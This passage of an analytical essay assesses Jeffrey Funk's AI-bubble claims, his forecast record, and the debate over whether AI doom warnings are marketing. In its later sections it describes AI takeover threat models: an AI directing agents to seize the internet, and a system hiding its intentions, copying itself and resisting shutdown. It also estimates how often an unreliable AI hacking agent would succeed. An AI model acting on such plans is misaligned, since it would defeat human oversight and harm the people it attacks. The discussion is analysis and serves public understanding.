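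Funk then said that AI fraud is "likely the biggest ever", and listed people convicted of fraud at other startups, such as Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos. The article quotes no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it doesn't show that either company reported a false figure. Using ARR is not fraud, though it can mislead, especially when customers come and go.

### Where the $35 trillion figure comes from

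Funk wrote three times in the first half of 2026 that the AI bubble had been estimated at $35 trillion, without naming the source. The source is almost certainly Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, whose article in *The Economist* he and Smith list in their MarketWatch piece. Gopinath had calculated that a crash like the dot-com one could erase $35 trillion in wealth worldwide, according to The Indicator from Planet Money's *How to make $35 trillion ... disappear* (2025). FX Leaders' *Ex-IMF Economist Warns $35 Trillion Market Crash Could Rattle Global Economy* splits this into $20 trillion in the US and $15 trillion elsewhere.

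So the figure is what people would lose if the stock market fell as it did in 2000. It doesn't measure how overvalued AI companies are. For comparison, the entire US stock market was worth about $70 trillion in 2026, according to The Spectator Australia.

A widely quoted estimate from the research firm MacroStrategy Partnership has a similar problem. It put the AI bubble at 17 times the size of the dot-com one, but the calculation also includes housing, offices and digital collectibles, as Goldstein explained in *The AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com frenzy*. Funk may be right that this is the biggest bubble ever, but neither estimate is enough to establish that.

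### Are investors paying for AGI or for revenue?

Funk has shown that AI companies lose a lot of money and that investors value them very highly, but he has much less evidence that AGI predictions are the reason for the high valuations. According to his author page, Anthropic was in talks that would value it at $60 billion when he wrote about it in early 2025. After its IPO in November 2026, it was worth over $1.3 trillion, about 22 times as much. But its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 alone. Unless revenue fell in 2026, investors are paying less than twice as much per dollar of revenue as they were in early 2025. If revenue nearly doubled in 2026, they are paying no more than they were then.

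Funk could reply that Anthropic got this revenue by charging too little. Tangermann reports that the company lost $42 billion in 2025, so investors must expect large future profits. Those profits might come from AGI, but they might also come from selling coding tools to most of the world's companies.

The best test would be to measure how share prices move just after an AGI prediction that comes without news about products or earnings. Funk's evidence is less direct. In February 2026 he described how shares in Adobe, Intuit and Salesforce fell after Anthropic released new tools and Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate many office jobs. This suggests investors took the threat seriously, but they were reacting to a product as well as a prediction. Shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have large AI businesses, also fell.

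Events in the autumn of 2026 also count against the idea that AGI talk drives prices. Altman had declared the Singularity in August, and AI systems proved famous conjectures in September and October. Yet Anthropic's IPO valued the company far below the $2 trillion that people had originally expected. Tangermann mentions investors' worries about debt and data center spending, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. AGI predictions may have helped raise valuations at first, but they could not keep them high when investors had doubts about spending.

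Executives also don't always talk prices up. In August 2025 Altman said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and that someone would lose "a phenomenal amount of money", according to LexisNexis. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI board chair doubles down on CEO Sam Altman's belief* that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, agreed. Executives risk little by saying this if they expect the losses to fall on competitors, but such warnings don't fit well with the claim that they are trying to inflate a bubble.

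Pichai said in PC Gamer's *Google CEO's warning about the AI bubble bursting* that the internet was profound despite attracting "a lot of excess investment", and that he expected the same of AI. Funk partly agrees. The line under the headline of Mind Matters' *AI Increased the Market Cap of the Magnificent Seven by $10 Trillion* (2024) reads "AI is here to stay, just not in these insanely high share prices".

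### How have Funk's own forecasts done?

Funk and Smith say they have warned of an AI bubble since February 2023. The later forecasts became more specific about timing.

| Date | Author | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Funk | "The AI bubble will pop" |
| Mid-2024 | Article on Funk's author page | "Just maybe, we have reached peak hype" |
| December 2024 | Funk and Smith | Expensive scaling "will likely hasten the popping of the AI bubble" |
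| December 2025 | Funk | The bubble "has begun to pop" (headline) |
| February 2026 | Funk and Smith | The bubble is "about to burst" (headline) |
| June 2026 | Funk | Will it pop, "or is the pullback another false alarm?" |

Instead, the market rose for most of this time. Goldstein's figures show the Nasdaq Composite index up 26% in the year to October 2025, and Funk wrote in June 2026 that it had risen another 20% since then. The combined gain was about 50% in the 20 months after he and Smith called the AI bubble worse than the dot-com one. Hype did not peak in mid-2024 either. When Funk announced in December 2025 that the bubble had begun to pop, he was right that CoreWeave and Oracle were in trouble, but six months later he was counting ten companies worth over a trillion dollars. He fairly admitted to "another" false alarm.

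Conditions have since moved towards Funk's view. In July, dshr reported that OpenAI had postponed an IPO planned at a valuation of at least $1 trillion. In August, *The Magnificent Seven's $4.6trn wipeout* (Anelli, 2026) described a steep fall in the biggest technology shares, although the S&P 500 was still up 9.3% for the year.

Bank of America's November survey of fund managers found a sharper change. The survey measures enthusiasm by the net overweight, the percentage of managers holding more technology shares than their benchmark minus the percentage holding fewer. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that it fell from 37% in October to 12%. Fifty-two percent of managers expected at least one of the biggest data center builders to announce a spending cut within six months. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham,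 2026) reports that a record net 38% said companies were overinvesting in AI.

This does not yet amount to a bubble bursting. The same managers still held more technology stock than their benchmarks, and only 3% predicted a recession. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion that week, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Prices may still be much too high, and a bubble can last for years. But Funk's early warnings had no deadline, and those that implied one were too early.

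His claims about productivity have held up better. Furman wrote in November that signs of higher productivity from AI are "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has older causes.

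Funk was less reliable about AI adoption. In December 2025 he reported that AI use at work had fallen, citing Census Bureau data and a survey in which use dropped from 46% to 37% in three months. Carollo and colleagues found adoption growing rapidly by mid-2026, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

An article on Funk's author page also says that AI is "dragging down economic growth" by diverting people and resources from better uses. Furman's estimates suggest the opposite so far. He used the Federal Reserve's economic model to calculate that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. The effect is small because the US imports most of the equipment. Furman also found that other private investment had fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%, so AI may be diverting some resources.

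Funk expects an enormous crash. According to the notes to his second El Podcast interview, the fallout could dwarf both the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis. In Furman's simulation, if the data center boom ends and the AI stock gains disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". Furman cautions that this is only one model. Debt is the main reason to think the damage could be worse. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI accounted for nearly half of all investment-grade bond issuance. Zhang Tao of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that a correction could unwind faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes from lightly regulated hedge funds and private lenders.

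## Are warnings of AI doom also hype, and where do safety-focused critics disagree?

Funk has said very little about AI killing or permanently disempowering people. He came closest in his first El Podcast interview, where he placed sceptics on the "edge of the coin", with boosters and doomers on either side. According to the host's summary, which doesn't mention extinction, he thinks the booster–doomer debate misses the point because most real uses of AI are limited, overhyped and decades away from having much effect. In a later episode, the disaster Funk predicted was financial. El Podcast lists shuttered data centers, broken pensions and a long slump in venture capital.

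His articles have the same gap. In Mind Matters in June 2026, he attacked the extraordinary claims that AI would replace radiologists and lawyers, cure cancer, make nuclear fusion economical and create thousands of billionaires, none of them about danger. The titles and blurbs on his author page, Mind Matters' *Jeffrey Funk*, don't mention extinction either. Even the "pessimists" in the title of his November 2024 article only doubt that AI will make enough money.

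So it would be wrong to attribute to Funk the view that doom warnings are a sales trick. His other arguments do suggest that an AI takeover is not close. In June he cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has long argued that people are always behind AI, correcting its errors. A system that depends on people in this way would struggle to overpower them, but Funk does not appear to have drawn that conclusion in print.

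Smith has been clearer about his worry, which is that people will trust AI too much. In the 2025 interview without Funk, he described asking chatbots when a retiree should start collecting Social Security. As with the car loan, they ignored the timing of the payments, as well as how long the person might live. Another chatbot confidently told him that Russia had sent bears into space, and made up names, dates and sources. Mind Matters reported that Smith was happy for people to use AI to jog their memory or generate ideas, but thought it risky to rely on it in finance, law and medicine.

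Smith thinks the danger comes from people believing AI is more capable than it is, whereas people who fear AI will cause human extinction think it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### Can a warning of extinction be a sales pitch?

According to the marketing argument, when a company says its product might one day kill everyone, listeners conclude that the product must be extraordinarily powerful and therefore worth a fortune, so they invest. Kersting's complaint about companies that call their technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate is one version of this argument.

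In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna group AI boosters and doomers together because both assume that machines are about to become enormously powerful. The economist Yanis Varoufakis, in a blurb for the book, wrote of "Big Tech's AI utopian hype and the resulting dystopian dread".

Calling a doom claim marketing could mean that the person making it doesn't believe it, that it helps a company make money, or that it is false. None of these implies either of the others. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warning about fires, but it can believe the warning, and the warning is true. An executive can repeat a warning without believing it, and the warning can still be true or drive customers away. A false warning can also be sincere and lose the company money.

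In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thought that they were mistaken, not that they were lying. He replied a week later in a letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he didn't get it, but that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed.

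Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* said that doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith while others exploited them.

### Who gains from the warnings?

The companies didn't invent the fear of AI doom, though they could still be using it as hype. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", ten months before OpenAI was founded and six years before Anthropic.

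If any of the warnings are insincere, Altman's are the most likely to be. He warned of catastrophe while gathering support for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with money from Musk, who shared the fear. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a popular product and large investors, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. In September 2026 he warned again that people could lose control of the future. If his warnings were marketing, we would expect them to be strongest when OpenAI had the most to sell, but that is when he played down the danger. A cynic could say that he expresses whatever fear is useful at the time, but he may also have changed his mind.

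Many people who warn of AI doom have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio is an academic. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton resigned from an Anthropic safety team the same week. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, quoted Benton as saying that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. Such critics can have other motives, including attention and donations, but the marketing argument is about company profits, so it doesn't explain their warnings.

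Meanwhile, many executives with far more to sell dismiss the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so the company evidently didn't need warnings of doom to attract investors. In September 2026, on the day Amodei repeated his call for slower development, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang sells the chips used for AI, so if a financial motive discredits warnings, it also discredits his reassurance.

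The marketing view also has some good evidence. Salon (2024) reported that Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who fears that the race to AGI could kill everyone, led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic had no product yet, so fear of AI did bring in money, though only about 0.15% of what the company raised in its IPO. Quartz also wrote that one of Amodei's long essays on the dangers of AI doubled as a "positioning statement" for his company.

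After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people read this as either a public relations disaster or "fear marketing" just weeks before an IPO that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Hubinger had also said that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which would be an odd thing to say as marketing.

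Hubinger's figure deserves scepticism whatever his motive. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Amodei a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Nobody has the data to calculate such numbers, and Axios explained that inside the labs, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Presenting them as measurements overstates the evidence, which is hype even if the speaker is sincere. It takes much less evidence to support the more modest claim that nobody yet knows how to control a system smarter than people, and that failing to control one could be fatal.

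### Do warnings frighten governments and investors?

If doom warnings are advertising, they also create political pressure to restrict AI. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and within about a day Senator Chris Murphy described "a blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues for beating China, wanted guardrails. Axios reported that the companies most feared both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election.

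Some politicians suspect that AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. Vice President JD Vance warned that AI firms' requests for regulation could be a "Trojan horse". The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford to comply with rules that small competitors can't, but it doesn't apply to every rule. A limit on the most advanced models would bind the leading companies first.

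A warning of doom can raise a company's value even if it makes investors worry about regulation. The imaginary company in the valuation example is worth $199 billion if investors see a 1% chance of AGI and $595 billion if they see a 5% chance. Suppose a warning raises their estimate from 1% to 5% but also makes them think the government might stop the company from selling AGI, which would leave it worth $100 billion. The warning still raises the company's value if investors think the government is less than 80% likely to do so.

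On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Choe reported his warning that, without a slowdown, an AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet in as little as six months to a year. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could make a disaster much less likely. Altman and Musk supported him.

On Monday, the main US index of chip companies closed down 5.9%, its worst day since 1 July, and Nvidia lost 3.4%, according to Luo (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 13%.

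Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also rose that morning. The analyst Gil Luria told her that if progress slows, companies like these can stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they have. Chip makers would lose those orders.

So the call for a slowdown did frighten investors, mainly those who owned chip stocks. Its effect is hard to isolate, because oil had passed $108 a barrel and investors expected another rise in interest rates. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, so the day's prices can't show whether the warning made either company more valuable. They are also almost no evidence of what investors thought about extinction. Investors were reacting to the prospect of lower spending, and they had little reason to price in extinction because no portfolio would pay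 out afterward.

Luria doubted the slowdown was real, because no company had announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. This is a fair test of sincerity, since a warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up. Anthropic did commit to independent evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares until 2027 to focus on safety. But dshr had reported a postponement in July, before the September alarm, so safety may not have been the only reason.

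If Anthropic's leaders were trying to pump up the price, the result was mixed. Two months of talk about extinction hadn't scared off all investors, and the company's IPO raised a record sum in November, but at a valuation well below $2 trillion.

President Trump rejected any slowdown and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Amodei's warning at least has a date, so people should be able to judge by September 2027 whether AI can do what he described.

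### Where the critics differ

The psychologist Gary Marcus is the most useful comparison with Funk. He shares Funk's doubts about LLMs and scaling, and in a 2025 *New York Times* essay he described belief in imminent superintelligence as a fever dream. In 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa joined the offer, but Musk never accepted.

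Marcus proposed five tests: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win the bet if AI passed three by 2029. These tests are much clearer than anything in Funk's forecasts. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that at least the mathematics test is within reach, which would count against Marcus.

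Yet Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later he told a US Senate committee that AI needed its own regulator and, like medicines, a safety review before wide release. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who became a critic of the technology industry, has also long argued that companies should have to show their products are safe before releasing them.

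Hinton and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, think the danger is close. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September and wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it". At an event in November he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected.

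The table gives each critic's latest known position. An empty cell means that no clear statement turned up.

| Critic | Is AGI near? | Are doom claims marketing? | What limits on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funk | No: "not now, not in 2 to 3 years, maybe never" (with Smith, 2024) | | |
| Smith | No, not with current approaches (2025) | | Caution in finance, law and medicine (2025) |
| Marcus | No (2025) | | A regulator, and safety review before wide release (2023) |
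| Bender and Hanna | No, and they reject the idea of AGI (2025) | Yes, they are another form of hype (2025) | Transparency, and accountability for harm that AI does now (2025) |
| McNamee | | | Proof of safety before release |
| Hinton | Yes: superintelligence is closer than expected (2026) | Makes such claims himself | No superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe (2025) |
| Christiano | Yes, by implication: high risk of takeover within three years (2026) | Makes such claims himself | |

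### Is doubt about AGI enough to set the danger aside?

The day after Funk and Smith published their December 2024 article on AGI in Mind Matters, the site's editors responded to Casey Newton, a technology writer who had accused AI sceptics of offering false reassurance (*Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering "phony comfort"*). His complaint is central to the disagreement, because someone who stops worrying because AGI is far off assumes that only AGI could do great harm and that there will be time to prepare later.

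Marcus rejects the first assumption. In his 2023 essay "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he argued that mediocre AI is dangerous too if it is unreliable and widely used. Smith would agree with much of that, though he hasn't called for the same laws. Marcus also worried about people deliberately using AI to do harm, and Funk's argument about unreliability is much less reassuring about that risk.

A criminal can use a hacking program that nearly always fails, even though an employer can't use an accountant who is wrong half the time. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company. If it attacks 100 companies and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting into at least one. The attempts won't be fully independent, since a weakness in the agent could make it fail everywhere, but the attacker still doesn't need 99.95% reliability. A successful break-in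 is also easy to recognize, so nobody has to check the agent's work.

Funk's argument is stronger against the idea that AI could seize control by itself. The system would presumably have to hide its intentions, copy itself and resist being shut down over a long period, and one visible mistake might alert people. That should be difficult for an unreliable system. Doubts about the reliability of LLMs are therefore a decent reason to think a takeover is not imminent, but they give little reason to dismiss cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, which could kill many people without ending humanity.

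The assumption that there is time to prepare depends on how sure the sceptic is that AGI is far off. Funk and Smith's forecast of no AGI within three years only runs to December 2027, and "maybe never" allows that AGI could still arrive eventually. If alignment takes ten years to solve and AGI is 15 years away, work on alignment has to start within five years. A person who is 90% sure that AGI is decades off still has to decide how to handle a 10% chance that it arrives sooner.

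Bender and Hanna instead object that talk of imaginary future machines draws attention away from the harm companies are doing now. In a February 2026 lecture listed by Voices of VR, Bender still focused on how companies market "AI". The risk of distraction is real, but according to Axios, Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Some remedies also address both concerns. Independent testing before release could catch a model that gives bad medical advice as well as one that helps design a weapon.
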